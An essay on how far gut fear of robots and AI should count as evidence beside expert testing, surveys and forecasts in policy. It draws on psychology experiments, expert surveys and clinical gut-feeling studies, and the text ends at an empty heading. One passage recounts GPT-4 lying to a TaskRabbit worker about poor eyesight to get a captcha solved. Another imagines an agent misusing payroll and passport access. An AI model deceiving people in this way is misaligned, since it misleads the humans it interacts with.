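# Gut fear of machines and expert evidence as guides to AI policy

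## The question and its terms

Gut fear of machines is a quick feeling that a robot or an AI system is dangerous, which comes before the person can give any reasons. Expert evidence takes longer to arrive and consists of the tests, incident investigations, structured forecasts and reviews that people with relevant knowledge produce. Governments that make rules for AI have to deal with both voters' fears and the evidence from ministry advisers, and the two do not always agree. People dispute how much weight the fear deserves beside the evidence, and much of the dispute comes from using the same words for different things.

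### Relic, film plot or warning

Some writers think the fear is a leftover from a more dangerous past. An essay in Quillette (2017) pointed out that before courts and states, unfamiliar people were always a potential threat, and even an abandoned campsite could cause alarm because it meant outsiders were nearby. On this view, people are wary of an AI system because it is another unfamiliar mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker added in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that stories of AI tyranny "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun similarly used examples from animals to argue that the urge to dominate seems to go with testosterone more than with intelligence. They also argued that worry about killer robots distracts from real dangers such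 as AI weapons.

Others blame fiction for the fear of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*). He likened the mood to a moral panic. Another text on the website of his firm, a16z, traces these fears to the myth of Prometheus and its descendants, Frankenstein and the Terminator.

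True stories can also become exaggerated when retold. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, failed to solve a captcha (the warped letters that websites use to keep out bots), hired a human through the errand service TaskRabbit, and lied about having poor eyesight. One studio audience gasped. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told the model to hire someone, had given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and had nudged it when it lost track of the task. The model did make up the lie, but it showed little of the initiative that Harari's version suggests.

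People on the other side think that those who fear machines have noticed something that experts miss, or that some experts would rather deny. Their suspicion about motives is easy to understand, since Andreessen invests in technology companies for a living. Peter Thiel, another investor, warned early that fear would lead to overregulation of AI. New Humanist remarked that his holdings in AI companies made the warning easy to dismiss, although the magazine itself called fear "a dangerous companion" for the rule of law. But alarm can also serve commercial interests. Quanta Magazine suggested that AI companies publish frightening anecdotes because a frightening product looks powerful, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that tales of machine takeover distract regulators from the economic and computing power that a few firms already hold. Because both sides include interested parties,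 questioning motives does little to settle the dispute.

The charge that experts miss things has better support, some of it from a critic of the fear of machines. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Howard recalled a report on technology trends that President Roosevelt commissioned in 1937. Its forecasts missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, although the science behind nearly all of them already existed. Howard was arguing that nobody should panic about an AI apocalypse, but the same record gives little support for leaving the matter to forecasters. His own forecast also looks wrong now. He wrote that no one was trying to build general AI, because the market wanted specialised systems.

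Specialists can be more anxious about AI than the public. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that most people find AI modestly useful, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. This was a journalist's summary, not a survey. Several employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that the systems they were building might kill billions of people. An outsider, the writer and computer scientist Newport, replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence is a fairy tale.

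### Three things that people call intuition

In an argument, "people's intuition" can refer to things that arise in different ways, such as a shudder at a robot's face, a veteran engineer's hunch or a majority in an opinion poll.

Gut fear needs no training, whereas skilled intuition is a quick judgement by someone who has learned from long practice with clear feedback. The standard account of skilled intuition is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Klein had spent much of his career on the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman much of his on its failures, so they expected to disagree, but they found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory and the expert recalls the answer.

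Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive but at first could not explain how. Researchers took the nurses back through particular cases and drew out a list of the signs they had noticed. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Like a person with a gut fear of machines, the nurses had a feeling they could not explain, but theirs came from years of observing sick and healthy infants. Kahneman and Klein argue that such skill can develop only if the environment offers reliable signs and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them.

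Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that separates a correct intuition from one produced by a crude mental shortcut, and strong confidence is a poor guide. Someone who feels certain that a machine is dangerous therefore cannot tell from that certainty whether it comes from practice or from a reaction to a rubber face.

A settled public attitude is what people tell pollsters about AI once they have had time to consider the news, their politics, their trust in the companies and their worries about work. It is distinct from gut fear, since someone can flinch at a robot in a shop and still tell a pollster that robots are a good thing, while others favour strict rules without ever having felt afraid.

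Psychologists who study robots measure people's considered answers and quick reactions separately. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* describes a common test for each. In the first, people rate 14 statements from 1 to 5, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions." In the second, they press keys to sort silhouettes of humans and robots, along with pleasant and unpleasant words, as fast as they can. Those who think well of robots should be faster when "robot" shares a key with "good" than when it shares one with "bad."

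The two measures need not agree. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* found that scores on the questionnaire and the sorting task were correlated among Dutch participants, but found no such correlation among Japanese participants. The analysis was exploratory and used a strict statistical threshold, so it could have missed a weak correlation in the Japanese group. The sorting task also measures liking and disliking in general, of which fear is only a part. Even so, poll answers do not measure gut fear, and a government that assumes they do may be wrong about what its citizens feel.

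### Hazard, risk and cue

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. A locked cabinet of explosives is a large hazard but may be a small risk. Both definitions are close to those in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task.

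The simplest way to combine the probability and size of a loss is to multiply them. A fault with a 1 in 100 chance each year of doing $1 million of damage carries an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and so does a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 million. Many people would still worry more about the rarer, larger loss, and that isn't necessarily a mistake. Multiplying fails if someone counts a harm as infinitely bad. Howard objects to arguments about human extinction on this ground, because any probability above zero would then outweigh every possible benefit. No innovation is perfectly safe, so the same reasoning would forbid all of them.

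A cue is the feature of a machine that sets off the fear, such as a near-human face. The nurses had learned to respond to signs that accompanied infection, but a cue for gut fear may not accompany any hazard. Three imaginary machines show how unreliable a cue can be as a sign of a hazard.

The first example is an imagined humanoid robot in a hotel lobby. It has silicone skin, a fixed stare and a mouth that moves slightly out of time with its voice. It only plays recorded greetings. It has no camera, network connection or legs, and it is bolted to the floor. Many guests would rather not be alone with it at night, but the worst it could plausibly do is give somebody an electric shock.

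A driverless taxi waits outside the hotel. Apart from the empty driver's seat, it looks like any other car. Everybody already understands the danger of a heavy object moving at speed among pedestrians, and investigators can count the taxi's crashes per million miles. A passenger might grip the door handle for the first ten minutes and be reading the news by the twentieth, though the risk per mile has not changed.

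Upstairs, the hotel's parent company runs a software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent has passwords for the email, the payroll and the customer records. It has no face or voice, and most employees have never thought about it. It could pay the wrong people, delete the accounts or send the guests' passport details to a stranger before anyone checked. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the review by Bengio and colleagues, AI agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for humans to step in before a failure does harm. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the talk of machines with a will to survive is mistaken, but she told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing."

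Mitchell also said that nobody worries that Sora, a program that generates videos, is plotting to avoid being switched off, because it does not talk to us. If she is right, the company could make its agent much more frightening by giving it a chat window and having it call itself "I", even if its passwords stayed the same.

The humanoid looks the most alarming of the three and the agent the least, but the humanoid could do the least harm. Because the machines are invented, they show only that how alarming a machine looks may not match how dangerous it is. We need evidence to know how often this happens with real machines.

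### Who counts as an expert

The people able to supply that evidence know different things. Builders know how a system was trained and what it did in internal tests, but their salaries and reputations depend on it. Outside evaluators test the system, usually with less access than the builders and less to lose from a bad result. Forecasters estimate the probability of future events and can check their estimates against what happened if the questions resolve soon enough. Social scientists study how people use the technology and how it affects jobs, trust and institutions. Safety engineers study how accidents happen, which often depends less on one broken part than on how parts, operators and surroundings interact.

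No single group of experts has all the relevant knowledge about even the driverless taxi. Its builders know how well the software recognises a cyclist in the rain. A safety engineer will want to know what happens if the car loses contact with its control centre on a level crossing, and a social scientist will want to know whether pedestrians start stepping into the road because they expect the car to stop.

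Bengio and colleagues drew on most of these groups. Their writers and advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and people from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They used research from the Forecasting Research Institute, and their reviewers included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A survey of 111 AI experts by Field (2025), reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that a government that consults a narrower range of experts may get a very different answer. Respondents rated their agreement with a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

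| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Two ministers could both truthfully say they had consulted experts on AI, yet have heard different views. One who asked only safety researchers would come away alarmed, while one who asked only engineers in industry would hear that the alarm is, if anything, a little overdone.

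The figures need some care because only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and safety researchers made up roughly a tenth of the sample, most of them recruited through a single fellowship programme. The survey also can't explain the gap. Safety researchers knew more of the theory of AI risk, which may be why they worry, but people who already worry are also the most likely to take up safety research and learn the theory. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning than the other groups, so each side has grounds for saying the other lacks relevant knowledge.

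In many trades, people find experts by asking colleagues. Firefighters, for example, know which captain they would want at a bad fire. Kahneman and Klein accept this method where there is evidence that the colleagues' agreement reflects successful performance. They add that most professionals are expert in only some parts of their work. An auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. For catastrophic AI risk, there is no record of past cases by which to judge expertise, and people in the field disagree about who counts as a colleague.

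### Four roles for fear in policy

Evidence about AI also tends to come late. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Gut fear is available at once, which is part of its attraction. But a government could use it in at least four ways, which place very different demands on it.

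Suppose many residents of a city are afraid of its driverless taxis. The city could treat the fear as **a reason to investigate** and order an independent review of the crash data. Such fears would only have to be right often enough to justify the cost of a review, and once the results were in, the city would use them instead of the fear to guide its policy.

Or the city could treat the fear as **evidence about probability** and raise its estimate of how likely the taxis are to hurt someone. This is justified only if residents would be more frightened of a dangerous fleet than of a safe one.

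The fear might instead be **a statement of what people will accept**. Residents may not want the taxis on their streets even if the taxis crash less often than human drivers, perhaps because they want a person to be answerable for a death. Crash figures cannot refute this objection, because it doesn't depend on how often the taxis crash. A good poll or a public meeting will also convey the objection better than anyone's gut reaction.

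Finally, the city could treat the fear as **a ground for a ban**, sufficient by itself to keep the taxis off the road. This gives the fear the most weight, because the ban would stand regardless of what the review found or what residents came to think after a year of taking rides.

Arguments about AI often confuse these roles. A campaigner who cites a poll of worried people as proof that a system is dangerous is treating evidence about acceptance as evidence about probability. A company makes the opposite mistake when it uses accident statistics to answer residents who object to being test subjects. The software agent upstairs complicates all four roles because hardly anyone is afraid of it. If the authorities look only where people are frightened, they will inspect the humanoid in the lobby but not the agent's access to payroll passwords.

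## What sets off the feeling that a machine is dangerous

Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed the best-known theory of how fear can come before any reasons for it. They proposed that humans and other mammals have a "fear module", a fairly independent system in the mind and brain that evolved to cope with threats to their ancestors' lives, such as snakes and cliffs. If they are right, a robot might frighten people by triggering a system that evolved for other threats.

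### An alarm older than machines

Öhman and Mineka describe four features of the module. It is selective, responding most readily to things that were dangerous to mammals over a long stretch of evolution, such as predators and heights. It is automatic, so a snake can set it off before the person is aware of seeing one. It is encapsulated, meaning that conscious reasoning has little power to stop it once it is active. It also has its own brain circuit, centred on the amygdala, a structure in the temporal lobe that other mammals have too.

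Encapsulation matters for arguments about machines because fear can persist despite what a person knows. Someone with a phobia of snakes is still afraid of a photograph of one, even though they know it can't bite. Öhman and Mineka suggest that an active fear module can also distort conscious thought, for instance by making people expect worse outcomes than the facts support. A person who is already frightened of a machine might therefore give a high estimate of the danger and sincerely believe that the estimate came before the fear.

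Some evidence for selectivity comes from phobias. Researchers in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland studied a total of 206 phobic patients. Raters scored whether the object of each fear was dangerous to people before modern technology, from 1 (probably never) to 5 (in most circumstances). Most of the fears scored 4 or 5. A phobia of robots would presumably score 1. Another group had students and biologists rate a list of supposedly ancient threats, and reached somewhat different conclusions.

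Öhman and Mineka consider the four features together because none is conclusive by itself. For example, they accept that long training can also make a response automatic, so the speed of a fear does not show that it is ancient.

Guns are a good test of the theory because they are dangerous but only a few centuries old. A selective module should respond more strongly to snakes than to guns. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review by Shapouri and Martin that found no conclusive advantage for either. In some experiments, guns and knives caught people's attention as effectively as ancient threats.

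Štolhoferová and colleagues then ran their own test on 119 adults, most of them Czech or Slovak. Sensors on two of each person's fingers measured the skin's electrical resistance, which falls when people sweat. Each person saw 28 pictures of one kind of threat, alternating with pictures of leaves, for five seconds each. About 30 people saw vipers, and groups of similar size saw steep drops, firearms or scenes of airborne disease, such as masked crowds and intensive-care wards. Afterwards, participants rated how much fear each threat picture caused, from 1 (none) to 7 (extremely high).

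| Pictures | Probability of a skin response | Average size of response (kilohms) | Average fear rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights | 42.0% | 20.7 | 2.79 |
| Venomous snakes | 20.3% | 12.2 | 3.41 |
| Firearms | 18.8% | 11.2 | 3.16 |
| Airborne disease | 15.6% | 9.8 | 2.57 |
| Leaves | 12.2% | 9.8 | not rated |

All four threats produced responses more often than leaves did, but only heights and snakes produced larger ones, which gives the ancestral threats a slight advantage. However, snakes and firearms did not differ reliably on either measure of sweating, and responses to heights and snakes differed much more than responses to snakes and firearms did. People evidently don't respond to pictures of dangers mainly according to how long those dangers have existed.

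The experiment has some weaknesses. Four in five participants were women, and with about 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference between snakes and guns. Every picture stayed on the screen for five seconds, so the results also provide little evidence about whether a snake can frighten people before they are aware of it. However, people's skin responded more often to pictures they rated as more frightening when these showed heights, guns or disease, but not when they showed snakes, which fits the theory. Štolhoferová and colleagues suspect that the response to vipers depended more on unconscious processing than the ratings did.

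None of the pictures showed a robot, but the theory and the evidence against it both imply that people have no evolved fear of robots as such. Robots have existed for less than a century, which is far too short a time for one to evolve. Anyone who fears them must have acquired the fear in some other way. The robot might resemble something people already fear, such as a hostile stranger (Pinker's alpha male, projected onto a machine, would be one example). Or people might have learned the fear from accidents, news or films.

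In Öhman and Mineka's theory, almost any cue can come to trigger the fear module if it regularly precedes something frightening. They expect such a fear to be harder to learn than a fear of snakes, or quicker to fade. But the results for firearms suggest that a learned fear of a modern threat can be about as strong as a fear of an ancient one.

Štolhoferová and colleagues also speculate that, because guns are uncommon in the Czech Republic, participants with little experience of them may have reacted to guns in general more than to the details of each picture. Few people have much experience of humanoid robots either, so they may likewise react to "a robot" without noticing whether this particular one can move.

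### Faces that are almost human

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed a cue particular to machines. He thought that people like robots better the more human they look, until the likeness is close but imperfect and liking gives way to a cold, eerie feeling. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley, after its shape on a graph of liking against human likeness.

Researchers argued for years about whether the uncanny valley exists. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, found only mixed support for it in the few tests others had run by then, and Wang and colleagues (2020) described a debate that had lasted a decade and a half. Researchers may have disagreed partly because human likeness is hard to put on a single scale. A robot with a realistic face and jerky movements could rank as more or less humanlike than one with a plastic face and smooth movements, and the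 shape of the curve depends on which ranking the researcher chooses.

There is also little agreement about the cause. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested the competing predictions of nine classes of theory. Each of 136 participants rated ten classes of stimuli for eeriness and coldness, under all conditions. The results supported an explanation based on configural processing, in which people perceive a face from the arrangement of its parts as well as the parts themselves. Someone very good at reading such arrangements will notice when the eyes are slightly too far apart, even if they can't say what is wrong.

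If this explanation is correct, the robot in the hotel lobby disturbs guests because its face looks slightly wrong, and reshaping the face could remove the feeling without any change to the electronics. Diel and MacDorman also point to recent studies in which figures modelled on animals caused the same feeling. This is hard to explain if the eeriness comes from a machine's intrusion on what is special about humans, since an odd-looking cat doesn't threaten anyone's sense of being human.

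Research on the uncanny valley mostly measures eeriness, which is not quite the same as a sense of danger. People can find a waxwork eerie without expecting it to attack them. The research is therefore relevant to gut fear only to the extent that the two feelings occur together.

### Machines that seem to feel

Most explanations of the uncanny valley concern a robot's physical features, such as human-like eyes above a doll-like nose. Gray and Wegner looked instead at the mind people perceive in the robot. They distinguish agency, the capacity to act, plan and exercise self-control, from experience, the capacity to feel and sense things such as pain, fear and hunger. They hypothesized that machines that seem to have experience unnerve people, because people expect machines to act but not to feel.

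In the first experiment, 120 people recruited in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a human-like face. Some saw its face, and the others saw it from behind, with only wires and electrical parts visible. Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control. Those who attributed more feeling to it were more uneasy.

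Both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so the discomfort was mild. The face could also have caused the unease and the belief that the robot had feelings independently of each other. Kaspar is an odd thing to fear, because other researchers have used it effectively to help children with autism.

In their second experiment, Gray and Wegner removed the face and gave 45 people only a written description of an imaginary supercomputer, the "Delta-Cray". Some read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, some that it could plan ahead and act independently, and others that it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the computer that was just more powerful, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel.

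A third experiment tested how people react to a person without feelings. Forty-four people saw a picture of a man and read that he was quite normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man without feelings scored 2.88 for unease, compared with 1.98 for the man who could not plan and 1.88 for the normal one. People seem to be uneasy when something has feelings they don't expect or lacks feelings they do expect.

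These experiments were small, with roughly 15 people for each version of the computer and of the man, and Gray and Wegner wanted to see them repeated with a wider range of robots. *Mind reading machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2024) reports that later studies have also found that people accept machines with experience less readily than machines with agency, and often find them eerier. But seeming to feel cannot be the whole explanation. Gray and Wegner mention that monkeys show the uncanny valley too, which suggests that it does not always depend on beliefs about minds.

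Gray and Wegner suggested that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might also be unnerving. This is a reasonable guess from the second experiment, but reading about a computer is different from talking to one every day. Their explanation depends on surprise, and the experiment was done a decade before ChatGPT. People used to software that apologises and says it is delighted to help may no longer be surprised. Gray and Wegner left open whether exposure to sociable machines would change the effect.

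*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) offers some evidence that people can be wary of a friendly machine without a body. One question in its survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom described AI as a possible "perfect friend" that is always there to listen. The researchers meant this as a hopeful picture, but 30% of respondents were concerned by it and only 11% were excited. Some written answers expressed anxiety about machines replacing people, which suggests a different reason from the one Gray and Wegner propose. Someone worried about replacement can dislike the idea of an artificial friend and still be sure that it feels nothing.

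### Machines that might not obey

The Delta-Cray that could plan and act independently hardly bothered anyone, but Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, found that autonomy can considerably affect how threatening robots seem. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the rest learned that the robots could only follow them.

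The researchers measured two kinds of perceived threat, which psychologists also use to study how one group of people sees another. Realistic threats are to jobs, resources and safety, and identity threats are to what makes humans distinct. People who had watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as more threatening in both ways. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. A statistical analysis linked this opposition to both kinds of threat, but realistic threats often accounted for more of it.

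At least two differences could reconcile this with the calm reaction to the Delta-Cray. First, Gray and Wegner asked whether people felt creeped out, while Złotowski and colleagues asked what robots threaten, and a machine can seem threatening without being creepy. Second, the robots in the video could refuse orders. A computer that plans ahead for its owner may seem like a better tool, but one that ignores its owner may make people wonder who is in charge. The video experiment combined autonomy with possible disobedience, so it can't separate their effects.

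A robot's autonomy may leave people torn about it rather than simply hostile. Someone may want a robot that can tidy the kitchen unsupervised and still be unsure about leaving it alone in the house. *Robocalypse?*, an experiment on 163 German university students, varied the autonomy of a robot called VIVA in a written description. Students did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings about VIVA when it was more autonomous, but they did feel more torn about it. This difference was not statistically significant in a further analysis with controls.

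People outside the United States also worry about human identity. Ferrari and colleagues describe earlier research in which 900 Japanese people commented freely on videos of humanoid robots in everyday life. Many wrote that the robots' presence would threaten human relationships and humanity more generally, or that someone would use the robots for evil, which is a fear of other people as much as of machines.

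Of the cues so far, autonomy has the most obvious connection with harm because, unlike a slightly misplaced eye, it leaves people less opportunity to step in. But participants in these experiments knew how autonomous the robots were only from the researchers' descriptions, and a description can make a machine sound more or less independent than it is.

### Bodies and stories

A nearby machine can seem more dangerous than one that makes decisions about people from a distance. Rodriguez, in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, reports on a British survey for the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. Respondents were more afraid of AI in household devices and driverless cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. Their greatest worry was that a robot might physically hurt them.

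This is a sensible worry about a car. But Rodriguez also cites the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who considers algorithms dangerous when they are secret, destructive and used on a large scale. One of her examples is predictive policing. If such a system wrongly marks someone as a likely criminal, that person may never see the machine.

The survey has a flaw that probably made the medical system look safer. Respondents had heard about particularly striking research on breast cancer diagnosis and came away confident that AI would not misdiagnose enough patients to put society at risk. Julia Powles, a researcher at Cornell, objected that nobody had yet proved this for computer diagnosis in general. Hearing about one well-chosen success may have reassured respondents as much as a film about a killer robot might have alarmed them.

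Many people picture AI as having a body. In a survey by Cave and colleagues, 622 people described AI in their own words, and a quarter of them mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues worry that this could draw public attention towards killer robots and away from biased algorithms. Thirty-six people didn't explain AI at all and only briefly expressed anxiety, with words such as "scary" or "creepy", which is close to pure gut fear.

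The survey gives some idea of how widely frightening stories about machines have spread. In it, 44% of respondents were familiar with the idea that computers might become more powerful than people, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely to come true. Films may have contributed to this, but only 14 people mentioned fiction when they explained AI. Two of them named *The Terminator*. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who wants to be loved, perhaps because its title contains the words they had to explain.

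Cave and colleagues rightly say that 14 answers are too few to support a conclusion. The low number doesn't rule out fiction's influence either, since a film can influence people who don't mention it. Another of their results is harder to fit with a simple account of media influence. British tabloids often illustrate AI news with pictures from the *Terminator* films, and the researchers expected people of lower social and economic status to know the idea of an AI takeover well, but 39% of them had heard of it, compared with 47% of better-off respondents.

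Naneva interviewed people for a doctoral thesis on attitudes to robots and concluded that fiction plays a part in how they imagine robots and that these mental pictures affect their attitudes. Interviews are good at revealing such connections but cannot easily show the direction of influence. People who already dislike robots may remember frightening films better. A director who wants to frighten an audience will also give an android a fixed stare because near-human faces are already disturbing. Viewers may then learn from the film to expect violence from a face that would otherwise only have made them uncomfortable.

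### Cues and hazards in the hotel

The three imaginary machines at the hotel present different combinations of these cues. The lobby robot has nearly all of them. Its face may suggest feelings, it stands close to guests and it looks like something from a film. It has no autonomy, but guests cannot know this unless somebody tells them.

The driverless taxi is the only one of these machines whose most obvious cue, a heavy vehicle moving near people, is part of its main hazard. Passengers can see from the empty driver's seat that the car is autonomous, but not whether the software drives better or worse than a person.

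The software agent also acts by itself, but no empty seat shows it. Employees would have to hear about its autonomy, as the people in the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues did. Employees would probably feel more threatened if the company called it a program that can disregard instructions than if it called it an assistant.

| Machine | Cues that could cause fear | Cues that are missing | Main hazard |
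|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in the lobby | Near-human face, apparent feelings, a body close to guests, resemblance to film robots | Real autonomy, though guests may assume it | An electric shock |
| Driverless taxi | A heavy moving body close to people, an empty driver's seat | A face, apparent feelings | A collision with a pedestrian or another vehicle |
| Software agent | Autonomy, if employees know about it | A face, a voice, a body, apparent feelings | Wrong payments, deleted accounts, leaked passport details |

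## When a feeling of danger counts as evidence

A cue that triggers fear can appear without a hazard, so a government cannot judge how dangerous a machine is from fear alone. Doctors have a similar problem with blood tests that sometimes come back positive in healthy patients. They find out how often the test is positive in sick people and how often in healthy ones, and we can judge gut fear the same way.

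### Fear as a diagnostic test

The hit rate is the share of dangerous machines that people fear, and the dangerous machines they don't fear are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe machines that people fear. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often fear occurs with dangerous machines as with safe ones. Estimating how likely a feared machine is to be dangerous also requires a prior, the probability of danger before taking the fear into account.

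Suppose, with invented figures, that people fear 90% of dangerous machines and 45% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.45 = 2. If 1% of 2,000 machines are dangerous, people will fear 18 of the 20 dangerous machines and 891 of the 1,980 safe ones. Of the 909 machines they fear, 18 are dangerous. Knowing that people fear a machine therefore raises the probability that it is dangerous from 1% to about 2%, but about 98% of the machines they fear are safe.

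The same fear is more useful if danger is more common. If 20% of the machines are dangerous, people will fear 360 dangerous machines and 720 safe ones, so a frightening machine has a 33% chance of being dangerous. In general, the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio give the new odds. Here, a prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 4, or one chance in three.

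If a person fears every machine, the fear has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it should not change any prior estimate of how likely a given machine is to be dangerous.

Calm can be evidence too. In the example with a 20% prior, people stay calm about 40 dangerous machines and 880 safe ones, so their calm lowers the probability of danger to about 4%. But this assumes that they have encountered the machine and could have been frightened by it. The employees at the hotel have never thought about the software agent upstairs, so their lack of fear isn't evidence about its safety.

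A million people's fear is also not necessarily much better evidence than one person's. Two independent signs of danger, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4. But the fears are not independent if everyone is reacting to the same fixed stare. After one guest shudders at the lobby robot, we would expect the next to shudder whether or not the robot is dangerous.

### Good hearing and jumpy animals

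A likelihood ratio depends on both how well the fear distinguishes dangerous machines from safe ones and how easily it is triggered. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolution of disease, illustrates the difference with an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. Lions tend to make louder noises than harmless animals, but the two ranges overlap. The gap between the average loudness of the two, measured in standard deviations, determines how well the impala can tell them apart. The volume at which it runs is independent of that gap, so an impala that runs at quieter noises may be no better at recognizing lions.

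In one of Nesse's calculations, the averages are two standard deviations apart, lions make 10% of the noises, and failing to flee from a lion does 1,000 times as much harm as fleeing. Under the best policy, the impala flees from 99.96% of lions and 91.3% of harmless noises. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, so an observer who sees the impala run should raise the probability of a lion from 10% to only about 11%.

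A second impala with the same hearing might run only from noises louder than the midpoint between the two averages. It would flee from 84% of lions and 16% of harmless noises. Its likelihood ratio would be 5.3, and its flight would raise the probability of a lion to about 37%. Its flight would be much better evidence of a lion than the first impala's, but it would ignore about one lion in six and so would probably die sooner.

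So a fear can protect the person who has it and still be poor evidence for anyone else. Raising the threshold makes the alarm more informative but causes more misses. Better information avoids most of those extra misses. When Nesse doubles the gap between the averages, false alarms fall from 89% to 65% of all flights, while the impala still misses only 0.07% of lions.

### Gut feelings in the clinic

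Medical researchers have measured gut feelings in this way. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019) studied 162 feverish children at a hospital emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Before seeing any laboratory results, doctors recorded whether they had a gut feeling that the child might be seriously ill. Parents reported whether the illness seemed different from the child's earlier ones.

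| Who had the feeling | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified paediatricians | 39% | 8% | 4.9 |
| Doctors training in paediatrics | 61% | 26% | 2.4 |
| Parents | 83% | 59% | 1.4 |

Much of the difference between the groups may come from how easily each became worried, rather than from experience making intuition more accurate. If one assumes bell curves like Nesse's, the gap between sick and healthy children is about 1.1 standard deviations for the paediatricians, 0.9 for the trainees and 0.7 for the parents. The parents were somewhat worse at telling the children apart and far more easily worried. The study was small, the two groups of doctors saw different children, and some parents answered up to 48 hours after admission, when they may have known more.

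Doctors' reassurance was more informative than their alarm. They felt sure that the illness would pass in 38% of the children without a serious infection and in only 4% of those with one.

*Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger likelihood ratio, from a study of 3,890 children in Flanders. Doctors' clinical assessments suggested nothing serious in 3,369 of them, but six of these children later went into hospital with a severe infection. According to the doctors' magazine Pulse, acting on gut feeling would have caught two of the six but also raised 44 false alarms. The likelihood ratio was 25.5, although *‘Gut Feelings’ Matter in Diagnosis of Kids’ Infections* gives a range of uncertainty from 7.9 to 82, about as wide as one would expect with six cases. Even with such a high ratio, only 2 of the 46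 gut feelings were right, because severe infection was so rare among these children.

That would be a terrible basis for 46 emergency operations, but Van den Bruel suggested less drastic responses in the University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored*: a very careful examination, a second opinion from someone more experienced, or clear advice to parents about when to come back.

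*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in England. Clinicians felt that something was wrong in 20% of cases. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling was not associated with later hospital admission or a return visit for worsening symptoms. It may have been largely a summary of signs the clinicians had already written down, among which crackling sounds in the chest had the strongest association with it. Clinicians who had the feeling also prescribed more antibiotics, which may have prevented some children from getting worse and hidden some of the feeling's value.

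Fear of machines can duplicate other evidence in the same way. If residents fear driverless taxis because they read about a crash that the city's safety review already includes, counting their fear as evidence would count the crash twice.

### The smoke detector principle

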